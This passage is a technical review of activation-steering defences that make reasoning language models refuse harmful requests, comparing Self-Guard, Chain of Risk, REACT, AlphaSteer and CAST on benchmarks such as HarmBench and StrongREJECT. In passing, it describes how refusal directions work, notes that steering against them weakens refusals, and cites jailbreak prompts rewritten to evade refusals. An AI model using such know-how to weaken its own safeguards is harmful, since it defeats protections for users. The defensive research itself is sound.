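The data are 1,000 harmful requests from STAR-1, a dataset for safety training. The model reads each request twice, once alone and once between two reminders, one in the system prompt and one after the request. Each time, the researchers record the hidden state of the last prompt token at every layer. With $\mu_o$ for the average over the original requests and $\mu_s$ for the average over the requests with reminders, the vector at each layer is

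$$v = \mu_s - \mu_o.$$

The formula printed in the paper is $\mu_o - \mu_o$, which is zero. This is evidently a misprint, since the text defines the vector as the average shift that the reminders cause.

When the model runs, the reminders stay in the prompt and the vector goes on top:

$$h'' = h' + \lambda v,$$

where $h'$ is the hidden state with the reminders in place and $\lambda$ is the steering strength, written $\alpha$ elsewhere. An average harmful request, which the reminders have already moved from $\mu_o$ to $\mu_o + v$, ends up at $\mu_o + (1+\lambda)v$. Self-Guard therefore extrapolates the reminder's effect. For Qwen3-8B, with $\lambda = 0.5$ at layer 20, the request moves one and a half times as far as the reminders alone would move it. For Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B the researchers use 0.3 at layers 30, 31 and 32 (counting from 0). If the vectors at neighbouring layers are similar,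 those three additions accumulate in the residual stream, and the extra push by layer 32 is closer to 0.9 than 0.3.

Zheng and colleagues chose these settings on another 200 harmful requests from STAR-1. This validation set had no harmless requests to test for over-refusal, so the settings may be stronger than a defender would want.

The fair comparison for Self-Guard is the same model with the reminders and no vector. The table shows results for both, with the unmodified models for reference. The first three columns give the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled, so lower is better. XSTest mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look dangerous, and a higher F1 score is better.

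| Model | Defence | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | FORTRESS | XSTest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 40.8% | 53.2% | 52.0% | 0.861 |
| | Reminders only | 12.0% | 27.2% | 24.4% | 0.925 |
| | Self-Guard | 4.8% | 18.9% | 17.4% | 0.893 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 35.5% | 53.9% | 52.2% | 0.831 |
| | Reminders only | 10.5% | 22.7% | 19.2% | 0.926 |
| | Self-Guard | 5.0% | 16.6% | 16.0% | 0.920 |
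| Qwen3-14B | None | 38.0% | 45.9% | 47.2% | 0.871 |
| | Reminders only | 6.8% | 18.2% | 14.4% | 0.931 |
| | Self-Guard | 3.0% | 13.0% | 11.2% | 0.910 |

Across these nine comparisons, the reminders account for between 76% and 91% of the total reduction. The vector more than halves the remaining harmful answers on HarmBench for every model. On Qwen3-4B, it lowers the rate from 12.0% to 4.8%, or from 48 harmful answers to about 19 out of 400 requests.

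The vector lowers the XSTest score of all three models, most of all for Qwen3-4B, where F1 falls from 0.925 to 0.893. On the other benchmarks, the vector makes the models answer fewer harmful requests, so the lower XSTest score most likely comes from more refusals of harmless ones. Self-Guard still scores better on XSTest than the unmodified models, but the improvement comes from the reminders.

ReasoningGuard, another baseline in the same study, prompts the model to reflect on safety and adds no vector. Its attack success rate was slightly lower than Self-Guard's on FORTRESS for all three models, and lower on HarmBench for the two larger models. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the STAR-1 data, which also supplied Self-Guard's requests, reduced the attack success rate to 1.5% on HarmBench but left it at 24.4% on the harder FORTRESS requests, no better than the reminders.

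### What the reminder vector contains

Self-Guard takes the least computation of the recipes, with two passes over each request and no judge or gradient. But its vector captures everything the reminders change, including the presence of a system message, a longer prompt and the repeated word "responsible". Comparing against a neutral reminder of the same length would show how much of the shift has to do with safety. Measuring the same shift on harmless requests and subtracting it would also help, because it would remove whatever the reminders do to every request.

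Zheng and colleagues argue that the vector helps the model act on risks it has already recognised. As evidence, they found that the vector raised the probability of a refusal word coming immediately after a word such as "illegal" or "harmful" in all three models. But their list of refusal words includes "so", "therefore" and "thus", which can just as easily introduce something other than a refusal. The lower attack success rates are better evidence that the vector closes part of the gap between recognising a risk and refusing.

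The recipe also relies on reminders to bring out a model's existing ability to recognise risks, so Zheng and colleagues expect it to work less well on models without that ability. They also report that the layers and steering strengths don't transfer between models.

### Chain of Risk: one direction for each safety principle

*Chain of Risk* replaces the single safety direction with twenty, one for each principle in a safety rubric. The principles include physical harm, privacy, legal compliance, medical misinformation and child safety. Two language models score each reasoning trace and each answer from 1 to 5 on every principle. In a check against three people on 80 samples, which gives 1,600 scores, the models agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with each other.

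For each principle $k$, the recipe collects hidden states from examples judged safe under that principle and from examples judged unsafe, averages each set, and takes the direction from the unsafe average to the safe one, scaled to length 1:

$$v_k = \frac{\mu_k^{\text{safe}} - \mu_k^{\text{unsafe}}}{\lVert \mu_k^{\text{safe}} - \mu_k^{\text{unsafe}} \rVert}$$

The last layer worked best on the two models used for the ablations. For each new request, a gate selects the principles for which the request's hidden state is closer to the unsafe average. The method then sums the vectors for those principles, multiplies the sum by the steering strength, and adds the result to the hidden state while the model processes the prompt.

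On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the method reduced unsafe reasoning traces on about 2,000 held-out prompts from 354 to 197, and unsafe answers from 360 to 203. On MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, another open reasoning model, unsafe traces fell from 237 to 54, but unsafe answers fell only from 212 to 161.

Naming each vector lets a defender see which principles triggered an edit and, in theory, leave out one that causes trouble. It is less clear that using separate vectors makes steering safer. In the ablations, steering with all twenty principles at once performed much worse than steering with selected ones, but no ablation tested a single vector built from all the unsafe examples. That test would be worth running, since different refusal directions gave much the same trade-off in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*.

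The split also probably makes some averages noisier, because the unsafe cases concentrate in a few principles, such as misinformation and legal compliance, leaving fewer unsafe examples for the others. And because the recipe adds unit vectors together, the size of the edit depends on how many principles are active and how similar their directions are. Four vectors at right angles to one another have a combined length of 2, while four that point the same way have a combined length of 4, so the same strength setting can produce an edit twice as large.

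More basically, it is unclear what the vectors measure, because the method uses the hidden state of the prompt but the labels come from what the model wrote afterwards. If the safe and unsafe examples have different prompts, each vector includes the difference in topic that REACT's pairing removes. Moving a request toward the safe average might then make the model represent it as more innocent, when a defender would want the model to recognise the harm. If the examples share prompts, hidden states taken from the prompt alone would be identical and their difference would be zero, so the measurement would have to include some generated text. The paper's main text doesn't specify which tokens are averaged, so anyone repeating the recipe has to decide this first.

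### Which concept to extract

All three methods make outputs safer, but a vector can do that by representing harm, favouring refusal or setting a cautious tone. The contrast used to extract the vector largely determines which of these it does.

To isolate refusal, *ALTSTEER* (2026) compares harmful requests that a model refuses with harmful requests that it answers, and takes the difference in mean activations at the last token of the chat template. Both groups are harmful, so harmfulness mostly cancels, though probably not completely, because a model is more likely to refuse the more blatant requests. A reasoning model sometimes refuses a request in one sample and answers it in another, so one could control for the request itself by comparing chains from the same request that end differently. As with REACT, the activations would have to be measured after the chains diverge.

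The choice of layer can also matter. *HARC* (2026) computes harmfulness and refusal directions for several chat models and finds that their similarity changes with depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the parent of one of the DeepSeek distillations, they are least similar in the late layers. If the distilled model kept that structure, a late-layer vector would be more likely to represent either harmfulness or refusal than a blend of both.

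Extracting the refusal direction cleanly still doesn't guarantee that steering with it will work. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* examined gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, and found three separable directions in its residual stream:

- A harmful vector represents how harmful the request seems before the model starts to deliberate. Steering with it shifted the model's behaviour smoothly, but damaged its abilities at high strength.
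- A mismatch vector represents whether the prompt and the chain of thought fit together. It affected how far the model trusted its own reasoning. Steering in the positive direction produced self-doubt and repetitive loops, and steering in the opposite direction weakened refusals.
- A refusal vector, of the standard kind, separated refused from answered requests better than either of the others. But it was brittle as a means of control, and steering with it sent the model into endless deliberation.

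A direction can separate refused requests from answered ones very well and still be a poor one to steer with. Suppose that a hidden state has two entries, that refused requests average (1, 10) and answered ones (0, 0), and that the model uses only the first entry to decide what to do next. The second entry separates the groups far better but has no effect on the decision. The difference in means is (1, 10), so moving the first entry by 1 also moves the second by 10, which can disrupt whatever else depends on the second entry. The case study doesn't establish that this happens in gpt-oss-120b.

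A model that never finishes thinking has also failed, but a test that counts only harmful answers would score this as a success because the model never gives one.

The case study interprets refusal in this model as the combined result of an early detection of harm, the written reasoning, and a mechanism that determines which of the two prevails. Two findings on the smaller gpt-oss-20b are consistent with this. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found no single direction that accounts for refusal in that model, whether the researchers took it at the end of the prompt, at the last thinking token, or as an average over the thinking phase. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' resampling experiments, gpt-oss-20b settled on an outcome gradually.

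The DeepSeek distillations often commit to refusing or complying in their opening words, and REACT's direction seems to suit them because it works almost entirely by changing the next token. This suggests that the choice of concept should depend on how the model reaches a refusal. For a model that commits early, a vector that redirects the opening of the chain may be enough. For one that deliberates over a policy, a harmfulness vector looks like the better candidate because it gives the reasoning a stronger signal of harm to start from, though the damage at high strength limits how strongly a defender can apply it. The evidence for using a harmfulness vector this way is thin, since it comes from one case study of one model. Neither that study nor the work on REACT and Self-Guard compared the methods on the same model and benchmarks.

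The way to rank candidate vectors for any concept is to steer with each one and let the model generate freely. How well a vector or probe separates two groups is a poor guide to how well it steers. In Zhang and colleagues' 8B experiments on StrongREJECT, a probe for unsafe outcomes improved from an AUROC of 0.71 at t2 to 0.75 at t4, but the direction they trained at t4 produced no gain.

To find out what a successful vector represents, one could ask the steered model whether the request could cause harm, as Zhao and colleagues did with chat models. A reasoning model will think before answering this question too, so the test would also have to check whether the model returns to its unsteered answer during the chain of thought.

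## Testing whether a chat model's direction carries over

Reusing a chat model's refusal direction would save a defender most of the extraction work, and the 2024 study alone produced one for each of its 13 chat models. But people who ask whether a direction "transfers" to a reasoning model can mean three different things:

- **Moving the vector:** compute the direction in a chat model and add the same numbers to the reasoning model's hidden states.
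- **Rerunning the recipe:** apply a method designed for chat models to the reasoning model, which gives a new vector.
- **Keeping the position:** edit the prompt boundary, where chat methods usually take their vectors, instead of a thinking token.

Any of these can work when the others fail. For example, a recipe could find a good new vector in a model where the old vector has no effect.

### Moving the vector

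No published experiment seems to have added a chat model's refusal vector to the matching reasoning model and compared it with a vector computed in the reasoning model itself.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B are the obvious pair to test, since both descend from the base model Llama-3.1-8B. Meta trained the first as a chat assistant, and DeepSeek trained the second on DeepSeek-R1's output, so the reasoning model never went through the chat model's safety training. Some of its refusal behavior probably comes from its teacher, DeepSeek-R1. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the same opening sentences had broadly similar effects in the Llama and Qwen distillations, which share a teacher but not a base model. A vector from the chat model may therefore represent something that the reasoning model never learned.

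The two siblings could still share whatever they inherited from the base model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) computed a refusal direction in the base Llama-3.1-8B and added it to two later versions. A version with only supervised fine-tuning refused 85% of inputs, more than the base model did with the same vector. The vector worked less well in the Instruct version, which had also gone through direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The paper suggests that the version with only supervised fine-tuning was more inclined to refuse. If so, a borrowed vector's success depends partly on the model receiving it, and it may work less well in distillations that answer most harmful requests. None of the three Llama versions has a separate thinking phase, so the result is only suggestive for reasoning models.

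The closest test on reasoning models is about cognitive biases. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar built a 470-item benchmark of 11 types of bias, such as base-rate neglect and framing. They compared chat models with their reasoning siblings, including the Llama pair above and the 7B and 32B versions of OLMo-3. A direction that controlled a chat model did not transfer cleanly to its reasoning-distilled sibling under the same protocol. This wording leaves unclear whether they moved the vector or computed a new one in each model. The title specifies a fixed unit scale, and one scale rarely suits two models. Zhang and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of 1, 8 and 12 for their three distillations, so a vector that fails at unit scale may only need a different strength.

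*First Token Matters* provides the nearest evidence for refusal itself. It found that chat models' vectors partly matched the hidden states of their reasoning counterparts until t0. A chat model's vector may therefore keep some of its meaning in the reasoning model, but reading a direction from hidden states is easier than steering with it.

Some of what a reasoning model does has no counterpart in a chat model. *Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) examined three DeepSeek-R1 distillations of Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. On politically sensitive prompts, mostly about the Chinese government, the models often skipped their reasoning and answered directly. Cyberey and Evans call this thought suppression, and they found a separate direction in the 7B model that controls it. They computed the direction in the distilled model itself, and it could not have come from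 a chat model, which has no thinking phase to skip.

Thought suppression probably matters much less for harmful requests than for sensitive ones. The models skipped thinking on 60% to 75% of the sensitive prompts but only 2% to 5% of the harmful ones. The 7B model refused 23.0% of harmful requests, and skipped thinking in fewer than a fifth of those refusals.

A borrowed vector that is partly right also has a cost, which a little geometry makes clear. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity between the borrowed vector and the reasoning model's own direction. Adding the borrowed vector at length $b$ moves the hidden state by

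$$c\,b \;\text{ along the model's own direction}, \qquad b\sqrt{1-c^2} \;\text{ at right angles to it.}$$

If $c$ is 0.5, the defender has to double the length of the borrowed vector to get the same push along the model's own direction. The movement perpendicular to that direction is then about 1.7 times as large as the push. If the model's own vector works at a relative perturbation of 0.4, the borrowed one needs 0.8, which is above the cap of 0.55 that Zhang and colleagues used for their smaller models.

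A cosine similarity well above chance can still be useless for steering. In a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, two random vectors typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so 0.1 is far above chance. But at 0.1, the chat model's vector would have to be ten times as long as the reasoning model's own vector to move the hidden state equally far in that vector's direction.

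### Rerunning the recipe

A method designed for chat models usually needs changes to work properly on a reasoning model, because the usual signs of refusal appear in different places. Cyberey and Evans note that the 2024 study estimated refusal from the probability of tokens such as "I" at the start of the reply. In Zhang and colleagues' 819 unsteered StrongREJECT runs on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first thinking token was "Okay" 85% of the time. The fourth was "I" 95% of the time, yet the model still gave harmful output in most of these runs.

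Searching the text for refusal phrases is also unreliable. Yang and colleagues found that a phrase list recognised only 36% of the refusals in 50 hand-labelled responses from the same model, while a dedicated safety classifier recognised 84%.

They also reran the difference-in-means method on this model. With the original chain of thought held fixed, steering had a much weaker effect on refusal than it usually does in chat models. That suggests a defender should steer early enough to affect the chain of thought, though the evidence comes from one model and 100 test prompts.

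Zhang and colleagues ran a broader comparison on this model, with two earlier steering methods among the six versions they tested. CAST adds a refusal vector only when a test on the hidden state flags the request. AlphaSteer learns an edit that should push harmful requests toward refusal and leave harmless ones almost unchanged. The team fitted both to the same model and the same training resources as REACT, and generated outputs three times for each version. The table shows the average share of outputs in which both the chain and the answer were safe:

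| Version of the 8B model | StrongREJECT (273 prompts) | SORRY-Bench-derived set (450 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 29.06% | 47.48% |
| AlphaSteer, adapted | 31.87% | 47.63% |
| CAST, adapted | 65.08% | 70.00% |
| Learned edit at the prompt boundary, with a gate | 71.31% | 69.85% |
| Edit at t2, no gate | 82.05% | 75.11% |
| REACT (edit at t2, with a gate) | 82.05% | 74.96% |

The StrongREJECT column is the better test of generalisation because the other set's prompts come from the same source as REACT's training prompts.

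Of the two earlier methods, CAST more than doubled the share of safe responses on StrongREJECT, while AlphaSteer raised it by less than three percentage points. On this evidence, there is no general answer to whether steering methods developed for chat models work on reasoning models.

Zheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer on three Qwen3 models in thinking mode, as a baseline for Self-Guard. The cells show the share of harmful requests that succeeded before and after steering:

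| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | WildJailbreak | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.8% → 39.5% | 53.2% → 47.5% | 44.3% → 43.9% | 52.0% → 45.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.5% → 36.3% | 53.9% → 53.0% | 40.3% → 44.6% | 52.2% → 56.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.0% → 30.8% | 45.9% → 43.0% | 33.1% → 27.7% | 47.2% → 41.4% |

AlphaSteer barely changed HarmBench results for the two smaller models, and the 8B model did worse with it on three of the four benchmarks. The 14B model improved on all four, by 3 to 7 points. On PAIR, harmful prompts that another model rewrote to get past refusals, its attack success rate fell from 37% to 15%. Self-Guard's safety reminders, used without any vector, did far better than AlphaSteer on all four benchmarks.

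Both sets of AlphaSteer results come from researchers presenting a competing method, who had more reason to tune their own. Zhang and colleagues describe their versions of CAST and AlphaSteer as controlled adaptations, not reproductions of the published settings. Fitting every method to the same data can handicap one designed for different data. The 82% against 32% result is therefore better evidence that REACT works than that AlphaSteer can't work.

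The Self-Guard comparison is more trustworthy than most tests of a rival method because four of its nine authors also wrote AlphaSteer and presumably knew how to run it, though they had a newer method to promote. Two separate teams also got nearly the same null result on different models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, so a mistake by one team is a less likely explanation. AlphaSteer badly hurt the Qwen3 models' mathematics, so it was changing the hidden states without producing refusals. A better adaptation could still exist, and the 14B results suggest that there is some effect to recover.

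### Keeping the position

In the six-version comparison, the version that edits at a thinking token gave 82.05% safe outputs on StrongREJECT, against 71.31% for the version that edits at the prompt boundary. The gap was about five points on the other set. This suggests that a thinking token is a better place to edit, but the two versions also differ in other ways.

Each edit uses a direction trained for its own position, so the gap could come from a better direction instead of a better position. The boundary direction is especially sensitive to how its training starts. Starting from zero instead of a mean difference raised the safe share by almost 19 points, more than the gap between the two positions. The edits may also differ in size, because each optimisation can produce a vector of a different length.

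The gates also differ, since one reads the prompt and the other reads t2. This probably doesn't matter for harmful requests. When Zhang and colleagues kept the edit at t2 and changed only the gate, the safe share was 78.75% with the prompt gate and 79.12% with the t2 gate.

In another run that compared both positions against the same unedited outputs, the safe share was 74.36% with the boundary edit and 76.92% with the t2 edit. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −4.03 to +8.79 points, so the boundary edit could be slightly better or the t2 edit clearly better. Across runs, the standard t2 edit gave safe shares of about 77% to 82%, and the boundary edit gave 71% to 78% when its training started from zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that editing during the chain complements editing at the boundary, but don't claim that it is always better.

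Even the weakest of those zero-start boundary results was about 42 points above the unedited model. Steering at the end of the prompt, where chat methods edit, seems to work in this reasoning model too, provided the defender trains a direction for the model at that position. A defender who already has software that steers there may be able to reuse it.

### When refusal takes several directions

A chat model's refusal vector supplies a single direction, but larger reasoning models may use more than one to refuse. The case study of gpt-oss-120b found three separable directions, and *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* did not find a single direction that accounts for refusal in gpt-oss-20b. If a model refuses through several directions, a chat model's vector could replace at most one part of that mechanism.

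Size alone probably doesn't explain this, because the 2024 study steered chat models with up to 72 billion parameters using a single direction. Both gpt-oss models were trained to reason about written safety policies, which could equally well have spread refusal over several directions. Comparing large and small reasoning models with the same training would separate the two explanations, but nobody has done this.

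Chat models also have more than one refusal direction, but the directions have a lot in common. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* listed the 3,000 internal features most closely tied to each of its 11 kinds of refusal. Any two kinds share between about 2,300 and 2,900 of them. This overlap may be why one vector is usually enough to steer a chat model. It isn't known whether the directions in gpt-oss-120b overlap as much, but their different effects under steering suggest that they overlap less.

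### A check before reusing a direction

A defender can find out whether a particular vector works in a particular model with a fairly small experiment.

1. **Compute the reasoning model's own direction** with the recipe that produced the borrowed one. Search over token positions again, even if the layer stays the same. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, the best layer was 11 for all three versions of Llama-3.1-8B, but the best position moved from the fourth-last prompt token in the base model to the last one in the Instruct model.

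2. **Compare the two directions at every layer** using cosine similarity. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) does this for base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. It also uses bootstrapping, which means recomputing a direction from random resamples of the prompts to see how stable it is. If resamples from the same model agree at 0.95 and the borrowed vector scores 0.9, it is nearly as good as a new one. If the resamples only agree at 0.6, the estimate is too noisy to judge the borrowed vector by, and more prompts are needed.

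3. **Steer with both vectors at the same length and the same tokens**, and add a random vector of that length as a control. Let the model write the whole chain and answer for a few hundred harmful requests and as many harmless ones. Judge the chain and the answer separately with a safety classifier, and count a chain that never ends as a failure.

4. **Repeat the run with different random seeds** if the results are close. With 273 prompts, Zhang and colleagues' interval for the difference between two edits was almost 13 points wide, so one run of that size can't tell apart two vectors that differ by five points.

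If the model's own vector works and the borrowed one does no better than the random one, the defender should use the model's own. If neither works, borrowing wasn't the problem, and the defender should next change the strength, the recipe and the position.

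## Choosing which tokens to steer

A defender with a working vector can add it once at the prompt boundary, once at an early thinking token, at each token in a short window, at every generated token, or near the end of the thinking phase. Researchers have tested single early edits fairly thoroughly but have barely tested repeated or late ones.

A steering edit affects later text by two routes. The token route is the change in which token the model writes next. The state route is later tokens attending to the edited hidden state in the layers above the edit, which happens even if the next token stays the same. A defender could reproduce the token route without a steering vector by inserting a word.

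### The first nine thinking tokens

Zhang and colleagues ran two position sweeps. In one, they trained a separate direction for each position from t0 to t4, added it once at that position, and let the model write the rest. They applied the edit to every request, without a gate, and ran 723 harmful prompts three times at each position on each of the three DeepSeek distillations. In the other, which used only the 8B model, they took the direction trained at t2, fixed its length at 11.2, and added it at each position from t0 to t8 in turn.

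The table shows how many percentage points each edit added to the share of StrongREJECT outputs with a safe chain and a safe answer. Without steering, that share was about 10% for the 1.5B model, 21% for the 7B model and 29% for the 8B model.

| Position | 1.5B, own direction | 7B, own direction | 8B, own direction | 8B, t2's direction throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t0 | −0.24 | +9.28 | +6.35 | +7.81 |
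| t1 | +11.97 | +14.29 | +40.90 | +55.19 |
| t2 | +17.83 | +38.71 | +49.69 | +49.45 |
| t3 | +12.45 | +36.87 | 0.00 | +45.42 |
| t4 | +4.64 | +11.60 | −1.83 | +27.47 |
| t5 | | | | +38.95 |
| t6 | | | | +8.30 |
| t7 | | | | +10.87 |
| t8 | | | | +12.21 |

When each position has its own direction, the gain peaks at t2 in all three models, including on the SORRY-Bench-derived prompts. In the 7B model, however, the difference between the gains at t2 and t3 is smaller than the variation between runs. The design also somewhat favours t2 in the two smaller models, because Zhang and colleagues calibrated the steering strength at t2 and reused it at the other positions.

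The vectors from t3 and t4 cause the collapse at those positions in the 8B model. They were longer than the t2 vector, so weak steering can't explain it, and the t2 direction works well at both positions. The sweep with a single shared direction is therefore a better measure of how steerable each position is. In that sweep, the gains peak at t1, about six points above t2, and stay large through t5, with an unexplained dip at t4. After t5 they drop to 8–12 points.

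The drop after t5 is less certain than it looks, because nobody trained a direction for t6, t7 or t8. A vector learned at t2 may work poorly on the hidden states at those positions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that later positions might respond to edits at several tokens or to more complicated controls.

Position t0 does poorly in every column. In the 7B model with a gate in place, it also damaged the outputs, with about a fifth of the StrongREJECT outputs lacking a properly closed chain followed by an answer, compared with 1% to 2% at t1. A defender who takes "as early as possible" literally and edits the first thinking token would gain little in these models.

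Qwen3-8B, which isn't a DeepSeek distillation, gave a different pattern in a single run. The largest gain was at t0 (5.9 points), and the edit at t4 lowered the safe share by 4.8 points. But the unedited model's score on the same prompts varied between 76.6% and 81.7% across the runs for different positions, so sampling alone can cause a five-point difference. The run mainly shows that any single edit has a small effect on this model.

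### One changed word

To find out which route the edit takes, Zhang and colleagues compared four versions of the same generation on the 8B model, with the edit at layer 20 and position t2:

- **Unedited:** the model runs as normal.
- **Full edit:** the vector goes into the hidden state at t2.
- **Token only:** the hidden states stay as they were, but the next token is the one that the steered model wrote.
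- **State only:** the vector goes in, but the next token is the one that the unedited model wrote.

In every version, the model continues freely after that one token. Over 8,676 outputs, the full edit raised the share of safe outputs by 50.67 points on StrongREJECT and 27.33 on the other set. Swapping only the token raised it by 49.57 and 26.81 points, so the token accounts for about 98% of the gain. Editing the state while holding the token fixed had no measurable effect (−0.24 and +0.74 points).

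A separate measurement supports this. Zhang and colleagues held the text fixed, added a weaker version of the t2 vector, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, using KL divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. The shift was large right after the edit and more than 80 times smaller one token later. The vector's direct influence fades almost at once, and its lasting effect comes from the word it caused the model to write.

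In a check on StrongREJECT, the edit changed the next token in 256 of 272 pairs of outputs, every time from "I" to "the". The unedited model almost always begins "Okay, so I", and the steered model begins "Okay, so the". If the steered model continues with something like "user is asking", as seems natural, the result fits Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that the distillations tended to refuse after opening sentences that described the request as someone else's. The vector would then work by making the model describe the request before starting to work on it. This link is an inference from the two studies, but it explains how a small change in wording could have a large effect.

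It also suggests why t0 is a poor place to edit. An edit at t0 first affects which token follows the opening word, and that token was a comma in all 819 unsteered StrongREJECT runs, so there is little for the edit to change.

Position t1 is harder to explain, because t2's direction works best there even though the next token is also nearly fixed ("so", in 99.8% of runs). The state route may help over a very short distance, with the t1 edit affecting, through attention, the point where the model chooses between "I" and "the". In the fixed-text measurement, the t1 edit shifted the model's predictions almost as much at t2 as at t1. That measurement used a different and much shorter vector than the sweep, so this is only a plausible explanation.

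The four-way comparison covers one layer and one position in one model. A model that gradually settles on refusing, as gpt-oss-20b does, may have no single word that matters as much.

### Neutral openings move the best position

If the edit works by tipping a choice of wording, its best position should depend on how the chain begins. Zhang and colleagues tested this by forcing the 8B model to start its chain with one of three phrases that mention neither safety nor refusal, and then adding t2's direction at each of nine positions after the phrase. These are the results on StrongREJECT:

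| Opening | Safe share without edit | Safe share with best edit | Best position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 28.21% | 83.39% | t1 |
| "First," | 64.22% | 76.43% | t5 |
| "Initially," | 65.45% | 80.34% | t5 |
| "First, let me think." | 78.27% | 85.84% | t9 |

The first two phrases are two tokens long and the last is six, so in all three cases the best position is the fourth token the model writes itself. Without a forced phrase, the best position is the second token. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the best position depends on the transition into reasoning, not on a fixed token number.

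The evidence for that conclusion is moderate. The gains after a forced phrase are small, between 7.6 and 14.9 points, and the best position is the one with the highest of nine scores on the test prompts. After "First," the fourth and fifth tokens gave gains of 12.21 and 11.97 points, and the fourth token's gain had a standard deviation of about 4 points between runs. But a shift in the best position from t1 to t5 or t9 is unlikely to be entirely noise, so a defender who changes the template or prefills the start of the chain of thought should search for the best position again.

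Without any steering (the unedited column), forcing the chain to start with "First," more than doubled the safe share, and "First, let me think." raised it to 78%. The t2 edit reached about 77% to 82% across runs, so a harmless-looking six-token phrase did about as well on these prompts as the trained vector.

Part of the explanation may be that DeepSeek's distillations learned to begin almost every chain with the same few words, whether the request is harmful or ordinary. Those words may lead the model to start solving the problem immediately. Any other opening would then make the model's existing caution more likely to take effect. This would also explain why the edit had a weaker effect after a forced phrase. It fixed 77% of the remaining unsafe outputs with the model's own opening, but only 34% to 43% with the forced ones.

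### The best place to predict and the best place to edit

In these models, steering works better at a token other than the one where a probe predicts unsafe outcomes most accurately. Zhang and colleagues trained probes on a separate collection of safe and unsafe chains and read the hidden states at several positions. For the 1.5B model, the average AUROC over layers on held-out data was 0.785 at the last prompt token, 0.867 at t2, 0.891 at t4 and 0.826 at t7. Prediction was best at t4, but the edit there gained only 4.6 points, compared with 17.8 at t2.

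For example, suppose a model writes either "I" or "the", each half the time, and nothing earlier in the text predicts which. It gives unsafe output 90% of the time after "I" and 20% of the time after "the". Just before the choice, a probe can do no better than chance, an AUROC of 0.5. Just after it, the word itself predicts the outcome with an AUROC of about 0.85. An edit before the choice that always produces "the" cuts unsafe outputs from 55% to 20%. Once the word is written, the same edit can affect only later text, so the outcome is harder to control even though it is easier to predict.

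The 8B model is more complicated because it writes "I" in almost every unsteered run, so the word gives a probe little information. The model's hidden states at t4 may hold more information about the prompt, or about the words that follow "I". A probe still measures how much information a state holds about the outcome, while an edit's effect depends on whether changing that state changes what the model writes.

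Zhang and colleagues tried reading late and steering early in a single run. They let the model write as far as t4, used a probe there to judge the risk, and for risky cases went back to t2 and steered. The share of safe responses on StrongREJECT was 73.6%, compared with 76.9% when they decided and steered at t2. The gap is too small to rank the two methods, but the better prediction at t4 brought no large benefit.

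### Editing the last layer at the prompt boundary

*Chain of Risk* instead adds the vectors once, at the end of the prompt, to the output of the model's final layer. Using the final layer sharply limits what the edit can do.

With $L$ layers, the state that leaves the last layer at token $i$ is $h_i^{(L+1)}$, and the model turns it into a score for every possible next token:

$$z_i = W\,\mathrm{norm}\big(h_i^{(L+1)} + \alpha v\big)$$

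Here $W$ is a fixed matrix and $\mathrm{norm}$ rescales the vector. Information about token $i$ reaches later tokens only through attention, which in each layer $l$ takes $h_i^{(l)}$, the state entering that layer, as input. The edited state is the output of the last layer, so it enters no other layer. The edit can therefore act only by changing the first token the model generates.

The researchers used greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token, so if the edit doesn't change the first generated token, the whole output is the same as without steering. By this reasoning, every chain that the method made safer must have begun with a different token.

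This argument is an inference from the paper's description, and no experiment in the paper tests it. The description is also inconsistent, because its pseudocode continues from the layer after the edited one, and no such layer exists. If the code edits an earlier layer, the argument fails. Anyone with the code could check by recording the first generated token with and without the edit.

The other study provides indirect support. Zhang and colleagues compared five layers at t2, including layer 32, the last in the 8B model. An edit at that layer could also work only through the next token, yet it gave 79.1% safe outputs, within the range of the other four layers.

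The layer comparison in *Chain of Risk* gave a different result. The researchers tried layers 7, 14, 21 and 27, counting from 0 in models with 28 layers, with 20 prompts for each setting. In the 1.5B model, steering at layer 27 cut unsafe outputs from 12 to 3, while steering at layer 7 produced one more unsafe output than no steering. In the 7B model, steering at layer 27 cut them from 16 to 8. The last layer was best or tied for best in both models, and the researchers recommend late layers.

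The size of the edit may explain why the two studies disagree about layers. *Chain of Risk* uses a strength of 2, scaled to the length of the hidden state. This appears to mean that a single active safety principle adds a vector twice as long as the state, more than three times the cap on relative perturbation that Zhang and colleagues set for their smaller models. After an edit of that size at layer 7, twenty further layers process a state that is mostly steering vector, whereas the worst immediate result of an edit at the last layer is one odd word. A late layer may therefore be the safest place for an oversized edit, while the choice of layer may hardly matter for a moderate one.

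### Windows and continuous steering

*Chain of Risk* tested whether several edits help more than one by adding the same vectors at each of the first 2, 4 or 8 generated tokens. Each edit had 0.9 times the strength of the one before, so the eighth had nearly half the strength of the first.

In the 1.5B model, unsafe output became more common as the steering window got longer. Of 20 prompts, 12 led to unsafe output without steering and 3 with the single edit at the prompt boundary. With windows of 2, 4 and 8 tokens, the counts were 6, 10 and 14, so the longest window did worse than no steering.

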